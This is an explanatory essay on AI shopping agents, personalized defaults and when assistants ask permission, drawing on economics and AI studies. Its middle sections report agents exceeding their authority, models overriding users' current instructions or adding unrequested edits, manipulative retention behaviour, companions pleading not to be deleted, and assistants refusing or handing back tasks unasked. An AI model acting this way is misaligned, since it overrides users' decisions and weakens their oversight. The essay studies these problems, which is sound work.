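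Walmart offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout. Albu (2026) reports in *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* that shoppers were about a third as likely to complete a purchase there as when they clicked through to Walmart's own site. Walmart replaced Instant Checkout with its own assistant, Sparky, which works inside ChatGPT but sends the purchase through Walmart's system.

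OpenAI kept the part of the service that helps people find products. The Keyword, a technology news site, describes new features that let shoppers browse products and compare prices, reviews and specifications, then pay at the retailer's checkout. Target, Best Buy and five other large chains had joined by then. The site reports that Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, a shared format for product information and orders, also usually leaves the final purchase to the merchant.

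Gap, by contrast, was pushing ahead with checkout inside the chat in March, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). Shopify announced the same month that millions of its merchants could now sell through AI chats while keeping checkout on their own sites. That figure measures availability, like the number of accounts with an AI feature enabled, and merchants may get the option without asking for it. In *Agentic Commerce Is Not The Next Voice Shopping*, Manic (2026) tells shop owners that they are already included by default, and considers agentic commerce still unproven.

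AI shopping is growing from a low base. *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part* (Jarboe, 2026) reports that orders from AI shopping on Shopify had risen 15-fold by September. It also reports that tests by the software company QAwerk found checkouts, product data and refunds not ready for agents. If refunds don't work properly, giving an agent a standing mandate to buy is riskier, because returning an item is the only way to undo its purchase.

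Shoppers also have to be willing to let an agent pay. Meta's AI agent, Muse, overtook ChatGPT to reach first place in Apple's App Store ten days after its launch. But persuading people to hand over their passwords, inbox and payment method will probably be harder, according to PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Tops ChatGPT as AI Agents Head for Checkout* (2026). So far, AI agents seem to have taken over much more of the searching and selecting than of the paying.

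### How agents choose between products

Whether an agent saves its user money depends partly on how well it compares offers. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and had AI models choose products from it. They randomly varied each product's position on the page, price, rating, reviews and labels.

Like people, the models chose cheaper and better-rated products more often, but price affected some models' choices much more than others'. All of them chose products in the top row of the page more often, though they differed in which column they chose most. They tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored and to choose those with the shop's own endorsement.

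Two people who give identical instructions to different AI agents may end up with different jackets, and neither would know why. If an agent comes preinstalled on a phone, it is a default that affects many later purchases without the user noticing. Sellers can also adapt to the agents. Allouah and colleagues found that small changes to a product's description, written to make the models more likely to choose it, could substantially increase its share of sales.

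Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. The models could get close to the best possible outcome for customers when search worked ideally, but did much worse as the number of options grew. They also strongly favoured the first offer, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better offer.

That gives us less reason to hope that agents will compare prices thoroughly. An agent can check 100 shops, but one that accepts the first reasonable offer saves its user little except time. Both studies used models from 2025, and newer ones may choose better. A model's preferences could also change with any update, without the user or the seller knowing.

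### Will agents make people spend more?

There is good reason to expect spending to rise, because each step that retailers removed took away a chance to reconsider, and a standing mandate removes the last such chance. The one-click study suggests that people buy more when steps are removed, at least from the shop that removed them.

An agent could also reduce spending by looking for a lower price, waiting for a sale or refusing to go over budget. It could ask its user every month whether she still wants each of her subscriptions, which would amount to full attention in the model used by Einav and colleagues. If inertia had raised a service's revenue by 87%, the average, the service would lose about 47% of what it earns from subscribers whose agents did this.

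These effects could easily occur together, because spending is price times quantity. If an agent led its user to buy 17% more, roughly the increase in spending in the earlier one-click study, it would have to find prices about 15% lower to keep her total spending the same. She might be pleased to get more for the same money, or she might not use the extra things she bought.

The Walmart figures hardly test the first prediction, even though shoppers bought less through the checkout with fewer steps. They still had to approve each purchase, and a senior Walmart official called the experience unsatisfying. People who asked ChatGPT about a product may also have been less ready to buy than those who clicked through to the shop. At most, the episode shows that removing steps doesn't help a seller much if people dislike or distrust the process that remains.

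Shopify's growth in orders also doesn't show whether agents raise total spending. A customer who buys a jacket through an agent might have bought one anyway, and a seller sees only what she buys from it. No published field data seem to show whether people spend more or less overall when they let an agent pay.

A bank could test how an AI agent changes spending by offering one to a large group of willing customers and randomly assigning them to approve each basket, set a standing mandate or wait six months. Card records would show their total spending at all shops, after refunds. Because the customers who wait would also have chosen to use the agent, comparing the others with them would avoid the self-selection problem in the one-click study. If pausing to approve a purchase restrains spending, the mandate group should spend more than the approval group. If the approval group also spends less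 than the waiting group, the agent's price comparisons are probably saving people money. The bank would need to run the trial for longer than three months, because the one-click effect was strongest at the start.

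## What happens when an AI system sets its own role for each user?

An AI agent that shops for thousands of people could ask every user to approve their purchases, or it could learn which users want to be asked. Learning this lets it give each user a personalized default, usually based on past behaviour. The agent then helps determine how much each user delegates to it.

### Four ways to set a default

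*Nudge Your Customers Toward Better Choices* (Goldstein, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes mass defaults, which are the same for every customer, from three kinds of personalized default. The last column of the table adds what each might look like in an AI assistant.

| Type | What it depends on | Example from business | Version in an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | The company's guess about most people | A child's car seat with its straps at the newborn setting | It asks everyone before it sends an email |
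| Persistent | The person's own past choice | An aisle seat for a passenger who chose one before | It stops asking about a command after she picks "don't ask again" |
| Smart | Data about her or people like her | A country code that matches the customer's location | It asks her less because other programmers rarely refuse |
| Adaptive | What she has just chosen | A sporty steering wheel for a buyer who picked a powerful engine | It makes the remaining edits after she approves the first two |

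Personalized defaults are most useful when people want different things and choosing is tedious. Sunstein (2013), in *Deciding by Default*, argues that people would soon be overwhelmed if they had to choose actively in every situation, and that personalized defaults avoid some of the problems of giving everyone the same default. He thinks active choice may be better when people like choosing or can learn something important from it.

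For example, any single inheritance rule for people who die without a will goes against what many of them would have wanted. In *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data*, Porat and Strahilevitz (2014) cite research in which 55% of married fathers but only 34% of married mothers left everything to their spouse. They propose paying a million Americans to study such choices carefully, then giving everyone else, as defaults, the choices of the participants most like them. People could see and correct the profile behind their defaults, or refuse personalization.

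In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how well software could predict which personal data people would let an AI agent share. They asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide which details, such as a passport or a payment method, it could share in various situations. In the test data, 69% of decisions were to share, so always sharing by default for everyone would have been right 69% of the time. A model that used each person's earlier decisions and those of similar people was right 85% of the time.

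When the model did not have a person's earlier decisions, it was right only 67% of the time, slightly worse than the mass default. The test also covered only "always" and "never" decisions, and people may be harder to predict when they want to decide case by case.

A default can predict behaviour well and still be a bad idea. Most American women take their husband's surname when they marry, but Porat and Strahilevitz oppose making this the default for all women, partly because social pressure may have shaped the preference. We should have a similar doubt about someone who approves whatever her assistant suggests out of habit.

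### When should an assistant ask?

Personalization can also determine an assistant's role, including when it asks before acting, what it offers unprompted, what it remembers and how much of a task it takes on. At present, such settings often have one default for all users. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), for example, describes a system for scientific computing with three levels. At "assist", an AI agent only proposes changes. At "approve", the default, it works freely in the user's project folders but asks before riskier steps. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation.

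An assistant that decides for itself when to ask needs a rule. The best-known one comes from *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999), which uses the example of LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings. In lecture slides, Mutlu explains that Horvitz's analysis gives two threshold probabilities. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one. Slides from the University of British Columbia show the underlying formula, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability.

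Here is a simple version. Let *p* be the chance that the user would approve an action. The action is worth *B* to her if she wants it and costs her *L* if she doesn't, and answering a question costs her *k*. If she answers carefully, the expected values are:

- act without asking: *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*
- ask first: *pB* − *k*
- do nothing: 0

Acting is better than asking when (1 − *p*)*L* < *k*, that is, when *p* > 1 − *k*/*L*. Asking is better than doing nothing when *p* > *k*/*B*.

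If an unwanted action is as bad for her as 20 interruptions, the assistant should act without asking once *p* exceeds 95%. The threshold falls to 50% for a wrong label on an email, which might be only as bad as two interruptions, and rises to 99.9% for a deleted database, which is as bad as 1,000.

An assistant with a high confidence threshold may have to ask the user often. When Wu, Yang and colleagues let their model decide only if it was confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it was confident in only 26% of cases, so the user would have had to answer the rest.

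### How often do agents ask?

On the hardest tasks, Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupt it, according to Anthropic findings reproduced by CFA UK, a professional body for investment managers. But an agent that asks for clarification may still act without permission. For example, it may ask which of two reports the user means, then delete one without asking whether it should.

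*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) separates the two. Pochampally, who also led the study of students using OpenClaw, gave ten AI models 156 short scenarios. Each scenario contained an instruction and a proposed action, and the model had to choose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The models then had to carry out 48 of these tasks with simulated tools.

All ten models stopped to ask the user less often when they carried out the tasks than when they judged a proposed action. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked 47.5% of the time when judging and 4.2% when carrying out the tasks. Pochampally can't say why, because the two versions differed in several ways. For instance, when the models carried out the tasks, they didn't see the proposed action and nothing mentioned permission.

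The models' judgements also depended on how the researchers worded the question. Switching between equivalent wordings changed how often one model chose to act by 52.5 percentage points. If an assistant's estimate of *p* is that unstable, a small change to its instructions could change how much its users delegate.

Models were less willing to take irreversible actions, but whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. The students who used OpenClaw seemed to care about both.

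Agents that ask users less often may also exceed their authority more often. Pochampally describes another test, AuthorizationBench, in which agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so less often when they had asked the user first.

### How an assistant can stop asking for good

The threshold rule assumes that the user answers carefully. If she doesn't, her answers can lead the assistant to stop asking when it shouldn't.

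Suppose the programmer in Chicago has an assistant that declines meeting invitations when they clash with her calendar. It asks her first only if it estimates that she is less than 95% likely to approve. She wants it to decline 80% of these invitations. For the other 20%, she would rather move the existing meeting.

The assistant estimates her chance of approving as (approvals + 1) / (requests + 2), a standard formula that starts at 50% and moves towards her actual approval rate. After 18 approvals in a row the estimate is 19/20, or 95%, and the assistant stops asking.

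If she reads every request, she refuses a fifth of them, and the chance that she approves the first 18 is under 2%, so the assistant will almost certainly keep asking. If she instead approves mostly by habit and refuses only 14% of the requests she should refuse, roughly the rate among Anthropic's testers, she approves 97% of all requests, and the chance of 18 approvals in a row is 60%. An early refusal only delays the point when the assistant stops asking, because her approval rate is above the threshold and the assistant's estimate of that rate will eventually reach the threshold too.

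From then on, the assistant declines every clashing invitation, including the one in five that she would have wanted to keep. She sees no requests that she could refuse, so the estimate never falls. It may rise if the software counts her silence as approval. She can still complain, but only if she notices that a meeting is missing.

When an assistant asks users too often, their answers can correct it. An assistant that asks too rarely doesn't get those answers, so mistakes that increase delegation tend to last longer than mistakes that reduce it.

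This example is hypothetical, but people do give the kind of answers that would cause the problem. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that how closely they monitor an agent depends partly on time and fatigue. In the data-sharing study, people agreed to share unnecessary data 78% of the time when the agent presented it as necessary. A model trained on those answers would treat them as a preference for sharing.

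### Ways to break the loop

One remedy is to keep asking users occasionally, at random. Goldstein and colleagues suggest using random defaults to learn what customers want. For example, a company could send half its emails as plain text and half with formatting, and see who switches.

Suppose the assistant asks about one invitation in 20, chosen at random. If the programmer answers carefully, she first refuses after about five questions on average, and that refusal will almost always bring the estimate back below 95%. But this takes about 100 invitations, and by then the assistant has wrongly declined about 19. If she still answers by habit, her first refusal takes more than 700 invitations on average, and after so many approvals, one refusal usually isn't enough to restart the questions. The assistant might do better to ask "Decline or keep?" with neither answer highlighted, because she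 can't answer that with a reflexive "OK".

Permissions could also expire. Goldstein and colleagues describe "reverting defaults", which return after a time to the setting all customers get. These annoy some customers but lead others to discover options they would have missed. An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last, and it helps if the programmer has changed her mind. But it doesn't break the habit of approving quickly, and after another run of quick approvals the assistant will stop asking again.

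A third remedy is to treat unreviewed approvals as weak evidence. Out of 100 clashing invitations, the programmer wants 80 declined. She approves declining all 80, but also about 17 of the other 20, so only 82% of her approvals reflect what she wants. An assistant that took this into account would put *p* near 82%, rather than 97%, and keep asking.

To do that, it would need to know how carefully she reads, perhaps from her response times. And more questions won't help someone who doesn't read them. It might be better to send her a short weekly list of the meetings it declined. A survey in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) offers people a similar choice for calendar entries, between an agent that proposes first and one that acts first and tells them afterwards. Telling her afterwards works if she can still undo the action.

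Porat and Strahilevitz's proposal avoids habitual answers by copying the choices of people who were paid to take their time. If people similar to the programmer still want to keep a fifth of their clashing meetings after careful thought, the assistant has a reason to keep asking her, even if she approves quickly.

Users can also keep some actions outside the loop by setting rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for actions such as paying a small fee or deleting an old record. Models seem good at following such rules. The three that Pochampally tested with explicit written policies applied them with at least 97% accuracy.

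Companies can set such rules too. *PegasusAI Studio* always asks before it submits a scientific workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. It also asks before editing files outside the project folders, because some of those edits could change the agent's own permissions.

### When past choices override a present instruction

A persistent default is based on the assumption that a person's past choices are the best guide to what she wants now. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) examines what happens when that assumption is wrong.

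In one experiment, six AI models each spent ten rounds discussing a personnel decision with a simulated executive, who had removed a senior employee. The executive then asked for a letter that went against the direction of the conversation, such as an offer to take the employee back. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the letter in 4 of 45 runs, while GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45. When five of the models got the same requests without the earlier conversation, they wrote the letter every time.

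Of the 197 letters the models wrote, 71 contained changes that the executive hadn't requested, such as added apologies.

Yang then tested how this kind of behaviour affects people in an online experiment with 360 Americans. Each played an investor who had backed a startup and later decided to withdraw, and asked an AI assistant for a letter cancelling the investment. Yang had scripted the assistant's replies.

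| What the assistant did | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent a suspension letter | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| Wrote a letter suspending the investment instead | 12% | 75% | 13% |
| Openly questioned or resisted the decision, or offered its view first | 47–61% | 0% | 39–53% |

The substituted letter worked as a default. Participants could ask for changes, but most sent it unchanged. They rated the assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than an assistant that had done as they asked.

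Of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter, 11 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. The other 34 said they wanted to suspend the investment, but so did 43% of the people whose assistant had followed their instructions. Some of the 34 may have been unsure about cancelling anyway, and others may have changed their view to match the letter they had just sent. The investment was also fictional, so they had little reason to read closely.

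Yang concludes that an assistant should treat its picture of a user as provisional and give priority to her current instruction. It can check whether she meant to change course, but this can make her less likely to follow through. When the assistant only offered to share its view, 61% sent the letter, compared with 88% when it wrote the letter immediately. Yang therefore suggests keeping such checks for high-stakes decisions.

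### Who gains when an assistant does more?

A company that sells an AI assistant may earn more if people delegate more, which gives it a reason to lower the asking threshold. Companies have long used mass defaults to increase revenue. Goldstein and colleagues describe a European railway that started adding seat reservations to online tickets unless customers unticked a box. The share of tickets with a reservation rose from 9% to 47%, which brought in an extra $40 million a year.

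Personalized defaults are harder for outsiders to check than a box that is ticked for everyone. Porat and Strahilevitz concede that when every customer gets different terms, it is harder to notice a merchant charging some people more. Similarly, if an assistant stops asking one user after a week and another after a year, neither user can tell whether the difference reflects their answers or the company's interests.

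The company could also justify a lower threshold as a convenience. In the formula above, cutting it from 95% to 90% means assuming that an unwanted action is as bad as 10 interruptions instead of 20, and few users could say which figure is right.

Companies don't always have an incentive to encourage more delegation. A company that charges a flat monthly fee must cover the computing costs of extra use, and an assistant that oversteps may drive customers away.

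Researchers have begun to test whether AI models promote their own use. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts to test for six kinds of manipulative behaviour, including brand bias, such as favouring the maker's own products, and user retention, or encouraging people to keep using the chatbot. The prompts are meant to draw out bad behaviour, so the results can't show how common it is in ordinary use. Separate prompts are also unlikely to reveal an assistant that takes on slightly more work each month.

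AI companions, which people use for company rather than for tasks, provide more direct evidence. Yang cites De Freitas and colleagues, who found that emotional appeals can keep people talking after they try to say goodbye. Yang also collected public posts about companions that begged users not to delete them. One user decided not to delete their companions after the companions cried.

A better test for working assistants would measure whether they expand their role more readily than they reduce it. Researchers could simulate users who approve everything for a month and then start objecting. If an assistant stops asking for permission after 18 approvals but starts asking again only after 50 objections, its design favours heavier use of the assistant, whatever the company intended.

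### An assistant that hands tasks back

Personalization could also lead people to delegate less. Sunstein (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes "choice engines", AI systems that help consumers choose by making up for missing information and for biases that lead people to harm their future selves. Losing a skill through too much delegation could be one such harm. An assistant might detect that the programmer hasn't written a difficult email herself for six months and suggest that she write the next one.

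Sunstein acknowledges in *Artificial Intelligence* that choice engines may have their own biases. A company would also have to be willing to build an assistant that sometimes recommends that people use it less.

Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* objects that the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works. The liberal case for letting people choose rests partly on the idea that they know best what they want, and it is weaker if a system can identify what they want more accurately than they can. The programmer may also let a good assistant judge which tasks to hand back, much as the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model checks a good subordinate less.

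People's reactions may depend on who decided that the assistant should hand work back. In one of the posts Yang collected, a programmer who wanted to learn had told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. Other users, who had never asked an assistant to hand work back, described assistants that stopped in the middle of a task and told them to enter the data in a spreadsheet themselves.

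## How can one tell whether a default left people better off?

An assistant that adjusts its role for each user should ideally do as much as that user wants. Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, a method called revealed preference. Defaults make this method harder to apply because they can change what people choose. If a user keeps AI drafts when they are on by default but doesn't turn them on when they are off by default, her behaviour suggests that she wants them in the first case and that she doesn't in the second.

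*Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) describes a cautious approach that Bernheim and Rangel proposed in 2009. It treats a choice as evidence of preference only if the person would make the same choice however the options were presented. If she would keep the drafts under one default but not under the other, the approach doesn't rank keeping them against not keeping them.

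This approach has two drawbacks. A company usually sees each user under only one default, so it can't tell who would have chosen the same thing anyway. The approach also doesn't show whether people who follow the default are better off, and they are the ones the default affects.

### People who choose the same under either default

Goldin and Reck avoid the first drawback by comparing groups. Suppose a company randomly assigns users an AI agent that is either on by default (opt-out) or off by default (opt-in). In the opt-out group, 86% delegate to it, compared with only 6% in the opt-in group.

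The 6% turned the agent on themselves, so they would presumably have kept it if it had started on. The 14% who turned it off in the other group would presumably have left it off. Because the company assigned the groups at random, both kinds of people should be equally common in each. Out of 100 users, then, 6 want the agent under either default, 14 refuse it under either, and the other 80 are passive choosers, who end up with whatever the default is. The share of active choosers who want to delegate is

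6 / (6 + 14) = 30%.

So 86% of users delegate under opt-out, but most of the people who made up their own minds didn't want to delegate. The calculation needs an opt-in group, so we can't repeat it with the Firefox figures.

The method also assumes, among other things, that nobody does the opposite of whatever default the company has set. If a few users do, the method counts half of them as keen on delegation and half as opposed, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. The true figure here would then be below 30%.

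Another assumption is that people who choose the same thing under both defaults choose what is best for them. But someone might turn the agent on under either default because she likes saving time today and gives too little thought to a skill she will need next year, and the method would count this mistake as a preference.

### What do the passive choosers want?

We don't yet know what the other 80 users want. If none of them wants the agent, 6% of all users do, and if all of them want it, 86% do. We can say that 30% of all users want it only if we assume that passive choosers want to delegate as often as active ones. Goldin and Reck call this assumption "consistency independence" and expect it to fail in many cases, because people with more at stake are more likely to make an active choice.

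For example, suppose 50 users want the agent and 50 don't. Those who want it would save only a few minutes a day, so just 12% of them bother to turn it on when it is off by default. Those who don't want it feel more strongly, and 28% of them turn it off when it is on by default. Usage is then 6% under the first default and 86% under the second, the same figures as before, but 50% of users want to delegate.

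Goldin and Reck tested the assumption with data from the company that Madrian and Shea had studied. There, 49.1% of employees joined the pension under opt-in and 85.9% under automatic enrolment. By the calculation above, 63.2% of employees were active choosers, and 77.7% of those wanted to join. But groups of employees with more active choosers also had more people who wanted to join, which suggests that passive employees were less likely to want to join.

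When Goldin and Reck matched active and passive employees by pay, age, sex and race, they estimated that 70.9% of the passive ones wanted to join. When they assumed instead that people stay passive because they have little at stake, the estimate fell to 56.1%. Either way, most employees seem to have wanted a pension, which is reassuring about automatic enrolment. An AI company with figures of 86% and 6% would find it much harder to tell whether its default left people better off, because four fifths of its users would be passive and the answer would depend on what they wanted.

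It could learn more by making the setting easier to change for a random selection of users. Suppose that with the easier setting, 20% turn the agent on under opt-in and 30% turn it off under opt-out. Active choosers then rise from 20 to 50 in every 100 users. Of the 30 new ones, 14 want the agent, or 47%. Only 30% of the original 20 wanted it, so the people who made the effort at first were unrepresentative. If the 50 who are still passive resemble the 30 who have just become active, about 43% of all users want to delegate.

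### Comparing defaults by what people lose

To tell which default is best, we need to know how many people want the feature, how much people lose when they get the wrong setting, and how hard it is for them to change it.

Suppose users can set how much an agent does alone on a scale from 0 to 1. Half of them want 0.2 and half want 0.8. Someone who stays at a default loses $100 times the square of the distance between the default and the setting she wants, so her loss grows faster the further off the default is. She acts as if leaving the default costs $10, so she leaves if she would lose more than that by staying.

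If the default is 0.5, everyone is 0.3 away from the setting they want and loses $9. Leaving the default costs $10, so nobody leaves. If the default is 0.2, half the users have the setting they want. The others, who want 0.8, would lose $36 by staying, so they pay $10 to leave, and the average loss is $5. With active choice, everyone gets the right setting but pays $10.

All this assumes that the $10 reflects a real burden, such as time spent in menus. It could also reflect a bias, since people may put off a change that would take them seconds, or overestimate its difficulty. They would still behave as if leaving cost $10, but those who left would lose nothing by leaving.

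| Arrangement | Who leaves | Average loss if the $10 is real | Average loss if the $10 is a bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default of 0.5 | Nobody | $9 | $9 |
| Default of 0.2 | Half | $5 | $0 |
| Active choice | There is no default | $10 | $0 |

A company that judged its defaults by how few people opted out would pick 0.5, where nobody does. But a default of 0.2 would save half of its users $9 each and cost the others at most $1 each. Thaler and Sunstein suggested a similar rule of thumb in 2003, which was to choose the default that the fewest people opt out of. The rule fails here because opting out costs users slightly more than living with a bad compromise.

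The rule of picking the default that the fewest people leave works better when leaving is easy. If people acted as if leaving cost $5, everyone would leave a default of 0.5 and only half would leave 0.2, so the rule would pick the better default. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell (2020), in *Optimal Default Options*, prove more generally that when opting out is easy, the rule is approximately right as long as people's biases aren't too large and the people who want one setting don't differ systematically from the rest in how hard they find it to leave.

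The example also assumes that everyone notices the default. In the search-engine experiment, an estimated 34% of users never considered the setting. If the same share overlooked the default here, 17% of all users would want 0.8 but stay at 0.2, losing $36 each. If the $10 counts as a real loss, the average loss at 0.2 would rise from $5 to $9.42, slightly worse than the $9 at 0.5. A compromise like 0.5, though it suits nobody, is therefore safer when many people will never change a default that is badly wrong for them.

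### Is the cost of leaving real?

*The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov, 2015) compared several explanations of why people stay with a pension default, including opt-out costs, procrastination, inattention and anchoring. The size of the gains and losses depended on which explanation was assumed, but the best default changed little. Thaler and Sunstein's rule did little harm even where it wasn't the best.

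That helps an employer choose a default contribution rate, but it is less help in deciding whether to have a default at all. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) models that choice. In the model, changing a pension is more of a nuisance on some days than others, so it can make sense to wait for a quiet day. But people also procrastinate, and may wait far longer than they would have wanted to. Requiring people to choose is best when they procrastinate a lot and their ideal savings rates vary widely. A default is better when most people want the same rate, or when they know too little about finance to choose well.

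A variation on the agent example shows why it matters how much people's preferences vary. In the two-group version, a default of 0.2 always costs half as much as active choice, however much of the $10 cost of choosing is real, because it spares half the users a decision and gives them exactly what they want. If instead people's preferences are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the default is 0.5, the 63% who are within about 0.32 of the default stay. They lose between nothing and nearly $10 by staying, with an average of $3.33. Making them choose would save them that loss but cost them whatever part of the $10 is real. So the default is better than active choice if more than a third of the $10 is real, and worse if less than a third is.

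*Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (Goldin and Reck, 2022) shows that this problem is general. People act as if opting out of a default has a cost. We can estimate the size of that cost from their behaviour, but not how much of it makes them worse off. The best policy is to get people to choose if hardly any of it does, but forcing everyone to choose is the worst policy if nearly all of it does.

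In a 2020 draft, Goldin and Reck applied this to a firm where employees acted as if changing the default cost an average of $2,028 for someone earning $40,000. Active choice was best if less than about 8% of that cost, or $160, was real. Otherwise the best default was 6% of pay, the most the employer would match. The threshold is lower than a third, probably because many employees wanted to save exactly 6%, so those who stayed at that default lost little. Choukhmane's estimate is much smaller, at $250, but it also leaves open how much of the cost is real.

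A cost of $160 for filling in a pension form seems high if it covers only the paperwork, but not if it includes several evenings spent worrying about retirement. Goldin and Reck suggest looking at what people pay to avoid similar chores, or asking people how they feel after opting out, though they see problems with both methods.

People act as if changing a two-click AI setting takes much more effort than it probably does. That is a reason to ask them to choose the setting themselves, provided the company asks only once. An agent that asks for approval forty times a day takes up time and attention with each request, so active choice can be right for the setting even if it is wrong for individual actions.

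### Three ways to find out what people want from AI

A company can use active choice, which requires each user to choose before she continues. The firm that Carroll and colleagues studied gave new employees 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join the pension. Only 5% didn't return it, probably because it came with legally required forms and the personnel office sent reminders. Employees who didn't return it were not enrolled, though the firm didn't advertise this.

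Software can force people to choose more easily than a personnel office can, but it can't make them think about the choice. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell warn that if the hard part is working out what you want, pressure to choose may just lead people to choose without working that out. People who choose actively can also choose badly. When Sweden launched a new pension system in 2000, it offered 456 funds and ran a campaign urging people to pick their own. The portfolios they picked did worse than the default fund, according to Bushong's lecture slides, *Default Effects* (2022). A new user who has to decide on her first day how independent an agent should be isn't in a much better position to choose well.

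Asking people to choose after they have tried both options deals with ignorance better, because people may reject something only because they have never tried it, as some Google users had done with Bing. An AI company could turn a feature on for two weeks and then off for two weeks for half its users, and reverse the order for the other half. It could then ask everyone to choose on a screen with neither option selected.

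If both halves make similar choices, the company has good evidence of what informed users want, but if each half prefers the version it had last, the trial has mostly measured habit. Goldin and Reck note that the order in which people see two versions of a choice can affect what they do. A month is also too short to show whether someone has lost a skill, so the trial would reveal more about convenience than about long-term harm.

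**Stated preference.** Researchers can ask people directly what they want, which is cheap and works for products that don't exist yet. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, published in November 2026, is the most useful example for AI. It surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each read descriptions of nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and said how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it.

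| Answer | Share of all responses |
|---|---|
| None | 16.0% |
| A little | 17.7% |
| A moderate amount | 25.6% |
| A lot | 25.8% |
| The entire amount | 15.0% |

How much people wanted the AI to do depended heavily on the task. For communication, 25.3% wanted it to do everything. For mental health and emotional support, only 10.0% wanted that, and 31.8% wanted it to do nothing. People wanted the most help with travel. Those who worried that life would become less fulfilling wanted less automation. Privacy worries made no clear difference after the researchers adjusted for trust and other factors.

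No answer accounted for much more than a quarter of responses, so any single level of delegation would be wrong for most people on most tasks. By Carroll and colleagues' reasoning, that much disagreement is a reason to ask people, or at least to set different defaults for different tasks.

People described in their own words how they would want the AI to work. In 48.0% of the usable answers, they asked it to carry out the task itself, and in 66.2% they asked it to help or advise, with many asking for both. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* concludes that people like to hand over much of the work while keeping authority over the decisions that matter. Some answers fit this well, such as one from a person who wanted help finding appointment times but wanted to approve each appointment before the AI confirmed it. But only 8.8% explicitly asked to review, approve or override what the AI did.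 Others may have taken approval for granted because the question didn't mention it, but the figure is weak evidence that most people want the AI to ask them first.

As with any survey of stated preferences, nobody had to live with their answers. A person who says she would review every email may not do it for long. The participants were also unusually comfortable with AI (61.9% had a positive attitude to it and 88.2% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable), so other Americans might want to delegate less.

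The three methods can mislead in different ways, so a company would learn most by using more than one. If users say they want to approve emails, choose approval when required to pick, and still prefer it after a month with each arrangement, a default that sends emails without asking is probably bad for them. If they say they want approval but turn it off after a week of prompts, the company has to find out whether they learned they didn't need it or just got tired of being asked.

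### Is there a preference underneath?

All of these methods assume that people have a preference that defaults hide and better conditions would reveal. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reject that assumption in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*. They argue that economists treat each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a flawed psychological shell and try to help the agent by correcting for the shell, even though psychology gives no reason to think that such an agent exists.

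They imagine someone who reasons flawlessly but has ordinary human feelings. In a cafeteria, she may still be more attracted to whichever of the cake and the fruit is at the front of the counter. She has made no error of logic or fact, so there is nothing to correct and no "true" preference between cake and fruit to uncover. Similarly, a user may be equally happy whether AI drafts are on or off.

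This is a serious objection to claims about what passive choosers really want, but less so to the rest of the analysis. The 20 active choosers in the earlier example want the same thing under either default, so we don't need an inner agent to explain their choices. Goldin and Reck acknowledge the view that people who choose inconsistently have no preference that should count. On that view, the 30% is the final answer and doesn't need to be extended to anyone else.

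Many mistakes about defaults are also simple mistakes of fact. If an Australian paid more for Microsoft 365 because she didn't know about the Classic plan, and she says she would have switched had she known, we can believe her without a theory of rational agents.

Sugden would rather judge an arrangement by the opportunities it gives people than by whether it satisfies their preferences. This standard supports easy off switches and clear notices, and it counts against Google's AI Overviews, which users can't turn off. But a company can't use it to choose a default when both settings are equally easy to leave.

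### What if delegating changes what people want?

Goldin and Reck's method assumes that the default affects what people choose but not what they prefer. This is plausible for a pension in its first year, but less so for an assistant that someone uses every day.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task than people who hadn't, by about 0.16 points on a five-point scale after adjusting for trust and other factors. They may have used AI because they already liked delegating, so this doesn't show that use changed their preferences. If use does change preferences, then after a year with AI drafts on by default, 70% of one office might want to keep them, while only 40% of a similar office that started without them might want them. Following the majority in each office would then mean keeping both defaults, even though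 the defaults had helped to produce those majorities.

We can partly answer this by asking why the preferences differ. If the first office discovered that the drafts were good, its staff are better informed, and their opinion should count for more. If they prefer the drafts because they can no longer write a difficult letter, their preference is a sign that the default left them worse off. The employer could tell the difference by having both offices write some letters without AI, at the start and again after a year.

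Even a clear loss of skill wouldn't show that a default left people worse off, because people can reasonably decide that a skill isn't worth keeping. Few drivers regret that they can't read a paper map. Asking people before they start whether they would accept losing the skill in return for the AI's help would be useful, since they still have the skill and can imagine missing it. Their answers would be uncertain forecasts, but the default wouldn't have influenced them yet.

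### Effects on other people

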